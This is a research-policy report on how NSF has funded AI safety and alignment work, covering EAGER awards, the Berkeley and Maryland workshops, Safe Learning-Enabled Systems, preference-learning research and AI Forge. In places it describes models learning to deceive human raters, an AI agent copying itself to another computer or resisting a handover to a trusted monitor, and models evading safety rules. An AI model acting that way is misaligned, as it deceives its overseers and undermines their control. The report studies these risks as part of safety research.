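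Devezer's objection is a good reason not to apply one result to every field, but a weaker reason not to run trials, which could show that staff choose well in engineering and badly in biology. Feeney's concern seems more serious for a test of staff discretion. The office is part of the Office of the Director, whose leaders have said they want more short grants and less dependence on panel consensus, so they may not welcome evidence that panels choose better. NSF could reassure skeptics by publishing each trial's design and main measure of success before it begins, and by letting outside researchers analyze the data.

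## AI safety awards made through these mechanisms

Searches on December 6, 2026 found no EAGER whose stated aim was to study AI alignment or loss of control, although NSF program officers have been able to fund untested ideas without a panel since 1990, before alignment was a recognized research subject. The closest match is a 2022 workshop grant of less than $100,000 to explore a possible Convergence Accelerator track. Most of the EAGERs on AI risk are about security, such as protecting AI research from theft.

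The searches covered the web and research preprints, in which researchers usually acknowledge their grants. They combined "EAGER" with alignment, human values, interpretability, deception, oversight, and existential or catastrophic risk. The search for loss of control covered only preprints. The searches did not cover NSF's award database or the terms "reward hacking" and "superintelligence". They also did not cover RAISE, Ideas Labs, British sandpits or the Convergence Accelerator's project lists, so it remains open whether any of these have funded AI safety research. X-Labs had no announced teams by early December.

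This section groups the awards by the purpose that NSF or the researchers state publicly. This is stricter than asking whether the work could help with alignment, since almost any research on how AI systems behave might. It can also miss researchers' real motives. A researcher who worries about humans losing control of AI may write a proposal about reliability because more program officers have money for that.

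### A workshop on provably safe AI

In October 2022, researchers met at the University of California, Berkeley, to plan a research program that would make AI "safe and controllable". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, organized the meeting for the Convergence Accelerator. CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* gives the subject as "Provably Safe and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence".

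The money almost certainly came from award 2230996, a $93,856 award that ran from September 2022 to February 2023. NSF describes it as a 50-person workshop at Berkeley on making AI safe for the public good. Planned topics included social media algorithms, human-robot interaction and the technical basis for regulating powerful AI systems.

Much of NSF's public description of this award reads like an internal review, which is unusual because NSF rarely publishes what its staff think of a proposal. The description praises the lead researcher's agenda, calls the application "a strong workshop proposal" and says that engineering and computing researchers had "very sparsely visited" the subject. Whoever wrote the assessment seems to have treated the lack of earlier work as a reason to fund the workshop.

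To prove that a system is safe, researchers write a mathematically exact statement of what it must or must not do, then prove that the system satisfies that statement in every situation the mathematics covers. Engineers already do this for some computer chips and critical software. At the workshop, Sanjit Seshia spoke about what researchers can state and prove about software and physical agents. Vikash Mansinghka discussed building AI from probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain knowledge in code that people can inspect. Russell covered ways to keep AI systems safe as they become far more capable.

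Some of the discussion questions dealt directly with loss of control. One was what it would take to secure the world's digital infrastructure so that unsafe AI systems could not run. Another was whether developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, using only transparent components with well-defined meanings. If so, they might not have to prove properties of large neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret.

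#### The companion workshop on ethical design

CHAI told participants that NSF would use their final report, along with one from a "sibling workshop" on ethical AI, to decide whether to fund a program of up to $40 million over three years. The maximum is about the most NSF could have spent on Track F, the Accelerator's program on online trust, and more than 400 times the cost of the Berkeley workshop.

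The University of Maryland held the companion workshop in September and October 2022 under NSF grant 2232404. Raschid's *C-Accel Track Recommendation* reported the workshop's conclusions and recommended a 2023 track on the "Ethical Design of AIs". Teams would have produced toolkits for designers, methods for independent audits, and training courses. The participants wanted practical improvements in the near future and set aside "far-future concerns" such as superintelligence.

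The two workshops divided the subject, with the Maryland group leaving formal proofs to Berkeley. Russell and his CHAI colleague Mark Nitzberg are also on Maryland's list of participants. But the Maryland report includes the objection that Berkeley's approach requires an exact description of good behavior, which probably no one can supply in most real situations. People cannot turn "drive safely" or "be honest" into precise standards, because what these require depends on the details of each case.

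An AI system may also lack the concepts that a rule needs. Many ethical rules for self-driving cars refer to pedestrians, and some refer to their ages. According to the report, most of these cars don't represent a pedestrian's age, and may treat a person only as a volume of space to avoid. A proof that the car never enters that space would be useful, but it would not show that the car weighs people's interests as an ethicist would want.

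The objection is strong against proofs that a system is ethical or beneficial in general, but weaker against proofs of narrower claims that matter for loss of control. "The program stops when an operator sends the shutdown command" is much easier to state than "the program acts ethically", and the Maryland report accepts that exact specifications have worked in fairly closed settings. However, an AI agent with internet access does not work in a closed setting. A proof that one program stops would not cover a copy the agent had started on another computer unless the researchers had thought to include that possibility.

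It is unclear whether NSF created either track. The Accelerator seems to have issued its last national call for the 2023 cohort, so NSF probably had only one chance. Even if NSF had spent the full $40 million, alignment might have received only a small part, because the agency could have combined the two subjects or preferred Maryland's. The Accelerator wanted usable products within three years, and an audit toolkit fits that requirement better than a theory of safe AGI.

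#### An EAGER for building AGI

NSF has used EAGER to fund AGI research, though the aim was to build AGI. Krishnaswamy (2020), in *Some Grant News*, announced an EAGER called "A Playground and Proposal for Growing an AGI", which he shared with James Pustejovsky of Brandeis University and Josh Hartshorne of Boston College. They planned to combine logical reasoning, neural networks and learning through interaction, using each for the problems it handles best. The Robust Intelligence program in NSF's Information and Intelligent Systems division funded the award.

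This grant shows that at least one program officer in computing was willing to approve an award with AGI in its title in 2020, when many researchers still considered the subject too speculative. An officer who accepts a proposal to build AGI would find it hard to reject one on controlling it merely because AGI did not exist yet.

### Machine ethics and interpretability

Some research shares methods or questions with alignment research without being about alignment. The best example in the search results is Michael Anderson's EAGER award at the University of Hartford, "Toward Ethical Intelligent Autonomous Systems, A Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior Paradigm", which appears in an appendix to the Maryland report.

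As the title indicates, Anderson wanted autonomous systems to act on ethical principles that are supported by particular cases. For example, if a patient refuses to take medicine after a robot's reminder, the robot could remind the patient again, call a nurse or accept the refusal. If ethicists agree about what the robot should do in several such cases, a researcher can look for a principle that accounts for their answers and apply it to new cases.

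Alignment researchers also want machines to act on human values, but modern AI systems learn their behavior from data and rewards, and they can learn something other than what their developers intended. A system might state the right principle about the patient and still not act on it. Anderson's approach helps decide what a machine should do, which is useful for preventing loss of control only if developers can also make the machine do it.

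In the appendix, Raschid lists 45 NSF grants for research on AI and ethics, of which three are EAGERs and nine are CAREER awards, NSF's five-year grants for early-career faculty. One EAGER is Anderson's, another is about the use of AI in cases of homelessness and child maltreatment, and the third is about how robots come into use during pandemics and natural disasters. Three in 45 is about 7%, somewhat above EAGER's share of all NSF awards, which ranged from 2.5% to 4.3% between fiscal 2017 and 2021. But the organizers describe the list as a subset and do not explain how they chose it, so the difference may mean nothing.

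Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works, would also belong in this group. Alignment researchers use it to look for signs that a model is pursuing something other than its stated task. The example found in the searches was a CAREER award, not an EAGER. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) reports that Ziyu Yao will receive $674,100 over five years to develop methods for understanding language models, with the aim of making them more transparent and useful. An EAGER could pay for only a small part of such a plan because it must end within two years.

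### The call with the Partnership on AI

In November 2018, NSF and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, invited EAGER proposals on AI's effects on society. Safety was the first topic listed in the call, which gave alignment researchers a clear opportunity to seek an exploratory grant.

Under NSF's *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Society* (2018), NSF and the Partnership expected to support up to 15 projects, with up to $300,000 each over two years. Researchers had to email a one-page prospectus by January 9, 2019, and get a program officer's approval before submitting a full proposal by February 28. Nobody could take part in more than one proposal. NSF's directorates for computing and for social, behavioral and economic sciences ran the call jointly.

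Fifteen grants of $300,000 come to $4.5 million, the size of the joint fund that the Partnership on AI announced. The announcement does not give each funder's contribution. Fifteen awards would have been about 5% of the 323 EAGERs NSF made in fiscal 2019, a considerable share for one subject.

The Partnership, whose members included technology companies, was therefore helping to pay for research on the harms of technology. NSF reduced this conflict of interest by making all the decisions itself. The Partnership had no say over how researchers used the money, and NSF did not consider whether an applicant belonged to a member organization. The Partnership could still have influenced the choice of topics.

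#### Would an alignment project have qualified?

The topics included "safety, robustness, and accountability of AI systems", the transparency of AI's conclusions, bias, privacy and economic effects. NSF also wanted principles for safe and trustworthy AI, including how people and AI systems should share responsibility. A project on whether human supervisors notice when an AI system misleads them would have fitted this description well.

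Other alignment research would have been harder to fit to NSF's terms. NSF gave priority to teams that combined computing with the social sciences, and it wanted projects to address the social challenges of AI. A mathematician working on a theory of how to make an AI agent accept being shut down would have had to find a social scientist and give a convincing reason for including one. Much of the theoretical work on alignment in 2019 was similar. The terms probably suited research on bias and fairness better, since social scientists already studied discrimination and could contribute data as well as ideas.

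The search results included one award from this call, to Sanmay Das at George Mason University. His project explored the use of AI "at the intersection of homelessness and child maltreatment". An AI tool that makes mistakes in such cases could leave a child in danger or contribute to separating a family without good reason, so the project concerned safety in the ordinary sense rather than people losing control of AI.

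One award out of a possible 15 is too few to judge whether the call neglected its first topic. NSF may have made up to 14 others, and some of them could have been closer to alignment. Anyone should be able to find them and read their abstracts in an afternoon by searching NSF's award database for "AI-DCL:", which every proposal had to include in its title.

### Security, bias and trust

AI security usually means protecting AI systems, and the data and computers they depend on, from people who want to steal, sabotage or misuse them. Research on loss of control treats the AI system itself as a possible source of danger. The two overlap. A barrier that stops a thief from copying a model may also stop the model from copying itself, and monitoring software may detect an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent. But a security researcher who considers only human attackers may give the AI system permissions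 that an alignment researcher would not.

#### The National Academies workshop

In September 2025, NSF gave the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine $250,000 for a workshop on securing AI (award 2538196). Jon Eisenberg led the project at the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience, and the award ended on August 31, 2026. According to NSF's *EAGER: Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, experts would assess current and emerging threats to AI systems, examine notable successes and failures, and identify what makes a system secure. They would then publish a paper with a research agenda.

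The plan covered threats to AI systems and "the risks that arise from their use." That wording is broad enough to include an AI agent that acts against its operator's wishes. However, NSF does not mention this possibility in its description, which emphasizes security in the usual sense.

A workshop is an odd use of EAGER, which is supposed to test radical ideas, but one practical advantage was that staff could approve it without outside review. Even under the $200,000 limit NSF set in December 2025 for approving ordinary workshop grants that way, a $250,000 application would have been too large. The money may still be well spent, because NSF and other funders often use research agendas from the National Academies to plan programs. The workshop could therefore influence far more money than a laboratory experiment of the same cost. Its value for AI safety will depend on whether the agenda covers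 AI systems that misbehave without an attacker's help.

#### Protecting AI research and sensitive information

Virginia Tech received $300,000 for *EAGER: Securing AI Research*, which runs from 2025 to 2027 and studies threats to AI research such as data breaches, stolen intellectual property and foreign interference. The researchers plan to analyze actual incidents and consult people in the field, then classify the threats that arise at each stage of a research project. Universities could use the classification to check, for example, whether they protect a finished model as carefully as its training data.

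The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, has a more technical project, under award 2537355, to protect AI workloads and unpublished research on supercomputers. According to NCSA's *EAGER: Unmasking HPC Abuse*, attackers can disguise their activity as routine maintenance or an accidental failure, and even attacks that leave few traces can disrupt research or corrupt its results. The researchers use AI to look for suspicious patterns in scheduling records, which show when each computing job ran and on which machines. The award number is close to that of the National Academies' grant, so NSF probably made this award in 2025 too.

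Such records could also help control AI agents, although this is not one of the project's stated aims. An agent that used a supercomputer without permission, perhaps to train or run another model, would have to start a job there. The scheduling system would normally record the job even if the agent gave a false account of its work.

Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, received $299,990 for an EAGER that uses language models to study threats to sensitive information. The university's Institute for Social and Economic Research and Policy lists the grant on an undated page, *EAGER: Using Large Language Models to Model Threats to Sensitive Information*. NSF probably made the award before December 2025, because the sum is $10 below the limit that applied until then.

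Connelly's title describes AI as a tool for modeling a threat. People often worry that a language model could combine many harmless documents and infer something that a government or company meant to keep secret. Studying that problem would help an archive decide what it can release, but researchers would learn less from it about whether the model would seek out secrets on its own.

#### Education and misinformation

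NSF also used EAGER for a themed call connecting AI with cybersecurity education, offering up to $300,000 over two years for exploratory projects. One EAGER award, number 2039613, tested whether people can recognize AI-generated material about science and technology. NSF describes studies with schoolchildren, university students and working adults, run with Carnegie Mellon University, the RAND Corporation and the Challenger Center. The award number suggests that it dates from about fiscal 2020, before AI-written text was common online.

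A more recent EAGER award in Auburn, Alabama, supports teaching cyber defense with the help of AI agents. According to NSF, the program that funds it mainly pays for students' education in return for government service. The project is meant to train a workforce, though graduates of such a course may one day have jobs monitoring AI agents.

The Convergence Accelerator's Track F was even further from alignment, because it dealt mainly with communication between people. The Hacks/Hackers toolkit, for example, was meant to help people and community moderators respond to misinformation about vaccines, according to NSF's *Analysis and Response for Trust Tool (ARTT)* (2021). NSF paid for it through research contract 49100421C0037, dated September 15, 2021.

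The security projects suggest that EAGER was still open to research on AI risk in 2025, at least when researchers presented it as security research. Applicants who study loss of control could do the same when their work overlaps with security, as it does in a test of whether an AI agent can escape from a restricted computer.

### What an absence of alignment awards would mean

The lack of an alignment EAGER in these search results is weak evidence that none exists. Many grants are barely mentioned outside NSF's award database, and keyword searches miss projects that use other terms. Anderson's project title, for instance, does not include "alignment", "oversight" or "control". Searching for "alignment" alone would also return many irrelevant grants, because in biology the word usually refers to comparing genetic sequences.

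A person could do better by reading the abstracts. EAGER awards have "EAGER:" in their titles, though not always at the start. The computing directorate made 533 of them from fiscal 2017 through 2021, and one reader could classify them in about 44 hours at five minutes each. A second reader should classify a sample independently, since people will disagree about cases such as Anderson's.

#### How many awards to expect

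Suppose that reader found no alignment awards at all. The result would be informative only if there was good reason to expect some. If each computing EAGER had a 1% chance of being about alignment, the expected number in 533 awards would be about five, and the chance of finding none would be:

0.99⁵³³ ≈ 0.5%

If the chance for each award were 0.2%, the expected number would be about one, and the chance of finding none would be:

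0.998⁵³³ ≈ 34%

If there were no alignment awards, it would therefore be unlikely that the underlying rate was as high as 1% of computing EAGERs, but a rate of 0.2% would be quite plausible. The calculation assumes that the awards were independent, which is not quite right, because one interested program officer might make several. Few American academics worked on alignment in those years, so 0.2% may have been close to the subject's share of computing research. In that case, program officers could have treated alignment like any other subject and still funded no work on it.

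The same result for fiscal 2022 through 2026 would be more informative, because alignment attracted far more researchers after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the number of good proposals presumably grew too.

#### Whether anyone asked

Even a surprising absence of alignment awards would not show that NSF had rejected alignment proposals. In fiscal 2021, the computing directorate declined only about five full EAGER proposals across all subjects. If alignment projects were failing, most must have failed before the full-proposal stage, either because researchers did not approach program officers or because officers discouraged them after a conversation or a Concept Outline.

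NSF publishes neither the outlines nor the proposals it declines, so an outsider cannot tell these explanations apart. They call for different remedies. If researchers were not asking, NSF could issue a themed call to tell them it was interested. If program officers were turning them away, a call would help only if it came with officers who understood the subject, or with money from outside their existing programs.

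Two cases make it less likely that NSF staff generally dismissed the subject as too strange. Staff in computing funded an attempt to build AGI, and whoever assessed the Berkeley workshop welcomed a neglected topic. The evidence is limited, since there are only two cases and a workshop is a much smaller commitment than a research project.

#### Other sources of money

Alignment researchers may also have needed EAGER less than people in other new fields, because philanthropists were offering them larger grants. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) describes Shi Feng's project on how AI models learn to mislead their human supervisors. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind the raters prefer. Feng's earlier research showed that a model can learn to exploit the raters' consistent mistakes and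 give wrong answers that look right. He now plans to develop ways for people to detect such deception, along with public tests for measuring it.

This research is close to what EAGER is meant to fund, and its stated purpose is to help people keep control of more capable AI systems. Feng's funding came from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, awarded his laboratory $820,000 for two years, more than twice what an EAGER can provide over that period. It gave another $680,000 to his collaborator Kiante Brantley at Harvard, and Schmidt Sciences also contributed. At the University of Maryland, Furong Huang received $1 million from Open Philanthropy to study how language models evade safety rules, according to TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*.

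A researcher who can apply for sums like these has little reason to spend time persuading a program officer to provide $400,000. EAGER could be most useful to researchers whose approach does not appeal to the few foundations in this field, because they may have no other source of funding.

Researchers can also seek funding for AI safety work through ordinary NSF grants. NSF awarded the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 for *RI: Small: Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, which did not go through any of the mechanisms for high-risk research. If panels are willing to fund such projects, researchers may have avoided EAGER because they could get more money through ordinary grants.

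A survey of US researchers who have published on alignment could help show which of these explanations matters most, without NSF's cooperation. Someone could ask them whether they had heard of EAGER, whether they had ever approached a program officer about an award, and what the officer said. Those who sought funding elsewhere could explain why. Their memories would be imperfect, and people with a grievance might be more likely to respond. But if 200 researchers answered and only five had ever approached NSF, discouragement by program officers could hardly be the main reason for a lack of awards.

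## Alignment research NSF funded through reviewed competitions

NSF seems to have put much more money into AI safety through ordinary competitions than through its mechanisms for high-risk research. The main example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it ran in 2023 and 2024 with help from the philanthropies Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

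A learning-enabled system is one that includes machine learning, such as a car that learned to recognize pedestrians or software that helps run a power grid. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million in two equal rounds. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures on its giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total.

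The funders divided the work much as NSF and the Partnership on AI had in 2018. NSF ran the review, using outside experts as usual, and made every award decision. The philanthropies' employees could not take part in any proposal, but the philanthropies could observe and had access to the proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. Open Philanthropy could therefore learn which academics wanted to work on safety and what reviewers thought of their ideas, which is useful information for its own grantmaking.

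#### What applicants had to promise

NSF wanted developers to be able to explain why their systems were safe and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Applicants had to define safety in plain English for the whole system, list the assumptions about its surroundings under which it would stay safe, and plan how to test whether it did. Teams asking for more than $800,000 had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF accepted statistical evidence as well as mathematical proof, because checking a learned component against every possible input may be impossible.

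NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries.

Some of the call is close to alignment research. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers should prevent. Suppose a delivery robot is trained to find the exit, but only in buildings where the exit is on the east side. In a building with its exit on the north side, it may steer skillfully around every obstacle and arrive at the east wall. The robot can still navigate, but it has learned the wrong goal, and alignment researchers worry about the same failure in much more capable systems. NSF also invited work on inspecting the internal logic of learned models to find unexpected behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

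However, requiring proposals to define safety precisely favored problems that researchers already knew how to define. An engineer can state that a drone must stay ten meters from any building, but a researcher with a new theory of why AI systems come to resist correction may be unable to define safety that precisely. NSF also returned proposals without review if they lacked a safety plan or a validation plan. The program therefore left a funding gap for early, untested ideas, which EAGER could in principle have filled.

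#### The awards

In October 2023, NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned for the round. The projects averaged about $990,000, more than three times the EAGER maximum at the time.

Most of the projects deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. University of Virginia researchers, for example, are creating rare but realistic traffic situations to find out when self-driving software fails. Only two of the 11 summaries are explicitly about systems that generate text or other sequences.

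Harvard's project, on the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term", is the most closely related to loss of control. Its researchers want mathematical assurance that AI systems will behave as intended, along with checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The work would bear directly on loss of control if the fail-safes still worked against a system capable of trying to get around them, but NSF's short summary does not cover this.

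The University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign share the other award. They are developing algorithms to assess how safely an AI program behaves in various scenarios and to enforce limits on what it generates. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so software can in principle check a partial answer and block any continuation that would break a rule. NSF expects the work to help "align AI systems with human values and societal norms", reduce bias and prevent unexpected failures. This is alignment research in the broad sense, and it would help with loss of control only for dangers that someone had written down as rules.

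Illinois researchers are also working with the University of South Carolina to design a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". In control engineering, a Simplex design pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. If the complex controller approaches an unsafe state, the simple one takes over. Researchers who study loss of control have proposed similar arrangements for AI agents, in which a trusted monitor can interrupt a more capable but untrusted model. Unlike an autopilot, a capable AI agent might try to prevent the handover.

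#### Whether the program continued

NSF set a deadline of January 16, 2024, for the second round and expected to make about nine more awards. It does not appear to have announced the results as it did for the first round, so the total number of awards is uncertain, but it would be about 20 if NSF kept to its plan.

The program then ended. Its NSF web page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is marked "Archived". NSF does not seem to have cut it short, since the 2023 call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024. The trade site Potomac Officers Club also described the January deadline as the final one at the time. Some of the four-year projects should still be running in 2027.

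### Human preferences at UMass Amherst

Scott Niekum's project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst has "AI alignment" in its title. It runs from September 2025 through August 2028 and received $599,969 from Robust Intelligence, a regular NSF program that also funded the 2020 EAGER on building AGI.

Niekum studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Shi Feng found models can exploit. Developers train one model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the first model scores highly. NSF's public award record, *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, states that these methods make very strong assumptions about what a preference means and ignore many sources of error.

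A common assumption is that each answer has some true value to the person, written r, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A is worth one unit more than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is worth two units more, about 88%. Developers use the formula in reverse to infer the values from people's choices. But suppose 73% of raters choose A because it sounds more confident, although B is more accurate. The formula then gives A the higher value, and training makes the model more confident instead of more accurate.

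Better theories of preference would help developers give AI systems the goals they intend, which would remove one possible cause of loss of control. However, NSF's abstract is about reliability, with examples such as language models that ignore instructions and self-driving cars that surprise their users. It does not discuss whether people could correct or shut down a system that had learned the wrong goal.

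### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In 2024 NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform for studying the internal workings of large language models. The award is nine times the limit for a RAISE, so NSF staff could not have approved it as a RAISE or an EAGER, the two mechanisms that bypass outside review.

Anyone can send a question to a commercial chatbot, but outsiders cannot see the computations that produce the answer. Some developers publish their models in full, but many of these models have more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Just storing 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 200 gigabytes of memory, more than most university laboratories can easily provide. The Northeastern team, led by the computer scientist David Bau, is using a supercomputer at the University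 of Illinois so that researchers elsewhere can run experiments on such models and observe their internal computations.

The platform is infrastructure, so its relevance to loss of control depends on what researchers use it for. One researcher could compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it deceives someone, then test whether the difference reliably warns of deception, while another could study grammar. NSF mostly emphasized scientific understanding, transparency and effects on society. Eleni Miltsakaki, the program director, said the platform would help researchers explore what makes language models "safe and secure", and connected this to President Biden's executive order on AI. The platform works with openly available models, so researchers cannot use it to examine the inner workings of a company's private ones.

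### Does the division need an explanation?

These awards make the missing alignment EAGERs look less surprising. In fiscal 2021, only about 3% of the computing directorate's awards were EAGERs. If alignment awards followed the same pattern, the chance that a group of n awards would include no EAGER is 0.97ⁿ:

| Alignment awards counted | Number | Chance of no EAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, UCLA–Illinois and UMass Amherst only | 3 | 91% |
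| All the awards described above | 13 | 67% |
| The same, plus nine from the second round | 22 | 51% |

Even on the most generous count, the chance of finding no EAGER is about 50%. A young subject might be expected to have more than the usual share of exploratory grants. If that share were 10%, the chance of finding none among 22 awards would be about 10%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The awards are also not independent, because NSF made most of them through one program.

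Publicity may exaggerate the division too, since NSF announced the competition's first awards to the press and small grants are easier to miss.

### Testing the explanations

If the division is larger than chance would produce, it could have several explanations, and applicants and program officers have said little in public to help choose among them. Miltsakaki and other NSF staff have described the programs they run, and universities have described the winning projects, but nobody seems to have explained why an alignment researcher used one route instead of the other.

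#### Program officers' expertise and interests

An EAGER needs a program officer who understands the idea and wants to fund it. NSF had such officers by 2023, since four program officers from three computing divisions ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Any of the four could have considered a Concept Outline on safety. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher who then headed one of the three divisions, said the program had drawn some fantastic proposals, according to the Potomac Officers Club.

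The officers' interests may still have affected which kinds of safety research NSF supported. The first-round awards lean heavily toward control engineering and formal verification, but the call did too, and perhaps the applicants did as well. A general lack of interest among officers is therefore an unlikely explanation after 2023, though it is more plausible for earlier years, and for theoretical work unlike anything in the officers' own fields.

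#### Researchers who do not know about EAGER

NSF publicly advertised Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with a deadline and a budget, whereas a researcher has to know that EAGER exists and then approach the right person. This difference would tend to push newcomers, of whom alignment has many, toward competitions. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning and on an older complaint that few researchers knew about EAGER's predecessor. Nobody appears to have asked alignment researchers what they know about EAGER.

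#### Private money

Speed is a poor explanation for why NSF funded alignment research through competitions rather than EAGER. Researchers who applied to NSF and wanted a fast decision should have preferred EAGER, though private funders that decide quickly could draw researchers away from the agency. NSF announced the first safety awards about five months after the deadline for proposals and eight months after publishing the call.

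Grant size is a more convincing explanation. In 2023 a researcher could ask for $300,000 through an EAGER or up to $1.5 million through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy helped create the larger option by putting $5 million into the competition. It could have encouraged NSF to use the money for EAGERs instead, as the Partnership on AI had done with its own contribution.

#### Wording that avoids catastrophic risk

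The two funders described the same program differently. Open Philanthropy classified its grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". NSF's program description covers robustness, uncertainty and human error but does not mention alignment, catastrophe or loss of control. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), a University of Pennsylvania article about one of the winning projects, likewise begins with the rapid spread of AI products since ChatGPT.

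A search for "catastrophic risk" would therefore miss most of the safety research that NSF has funded. But applicants would have the same reason to use cautious language in an EAGER proposal as in an ordinary one. Cautious wording therefore explains why alignment awards are hard to find, but not why they would come through one funding mechanism rather than another. Niekum's award also shows that an applicant could put "alignment" in a title in 2025 and still get funded.

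#### The rule against ordinary projects

NSF does not allow researchers to use EAGER for work that suits an ordinary proposal. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems accepted proposals from February 2023 to January 2024, so a program officer who received an outline on AI safety during that period had good reason to direct its author there. The Robust Intelligence award at UMass Amherst suggests that alignment research can also fit a regular program when no special competition is open.

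The rule may also help explain why most of the EAGERs on AI risk concern security, which NSF had excluded from the safety competition. But most of the known security awards date from 2025, after the competition had closed, so the timing doesn't fit this explanation well.

This explanation is the best supported because it follows from published rules, but it covers only part of the record. NSF had no dedicated safety competition before 2023. The rule also applies to individual projects rather than whole subjects, so a radically new approach to alignment would still qualify for an EAGER. NSF's Robust Intelligence program funded an EAGER on building AGI even though it already funded AI research routinely. Together with the larger grants, the rule probably explains most of any real division in 2023 and 2024. For other years, there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations.

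### NSF's AI priorities in 2026

NSF now calls its AI work "super intelligence" research. It uses the term for AI in general, whereas alignment researchers use it for AI far more capable than people. President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NSF is changing its communications to comply. The X-Labs topic on AI for physical systems was renamed in the same period. Anyone searching future NSF awards for "superintelligence" will have to account for both meanings.

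NSF's overview, *Super Intelligence*, puts the agency's investment at more than $700 million a year. In early December 2026 it listed five activities: fundamental research, practical applications, research infrastructure, workforce training and partnerships. None of the funding opportunities listed with them is specifically about safety or alignment. An older version, copied in Virginia Commonwealth University's *Artificial Intelligence*, had a separate heading for "Trustworthy and ethical AI".

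The missing heading does not prove that NSF has cut safety research. Both versions give the same $700 million figure, and safety had only a small share even when NSF was promoting it. The $10 million planned for each round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about 1.4% of that sum. The current list includes programs that could fund alignment research, such as one on AI and formal methods and the computing directorate's core programs, but a researcher reading it would not learn that NSF wants such work.

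#### The AI Action Plan and what followed

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included safety research as a matter of national security. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the plan recommends a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to seek breakthroughs in AI interpretability, control and robustness. The stated reason is that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use when the stakes are high.

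NSF's first large investment after the plan was the $100 million it announced for five AI research institutes and a central hub. NSF lists their subjects as mental health, materials discovery, science education, drug development and collaboration between people and AI. The last could include research on human oversight, but the emphasis is on applying AI rather than on alignment. NSF has also encouraged researchers to fit their proposals to the Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to speed up science with AI.

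#### AI Forge

The plan's safety recommendation received funding in June 2026, when NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a joint program that works closely with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university teams to work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Under "AI control", NSF and DARPA want evidence that today's models stay within limits, as well as groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". This work is closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the 2023 safety competition.

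The program's purpose is narrower than that phrase suggests. DARPA (2026) describes research that meets national security needs without duplicating companies' work, and hopes AI companies will later invest in the same areas. A method for controlling a military AI agent might well work for a civilian one, but military and intelligence agencies help choose the problems.

AI Forge resembles the Convergence Accelerator more than an ordinary NSF competition. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform. A governing council chooses which teams will pitch, in person or online, and then picks the winners. In the first cycle, a project could receive up to $1.5 million for 12 months, more than seven times what a full-size EAGER provides in a year. Computing costs were budgeted separately,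 which matters for research on the largest models. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, which excludes some academics who could hold an EAGER.

By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined. Joining takes little effort, but the number suggests that universities respond when the government advertises money for this kind of research, which gives some support to the idea that lack of awareness holds EAGER back. GovSignals listed no active projects then, although the first cycle had closed. The problems it lists for the second cycle include controlling AI systems that do research on their own and checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise.
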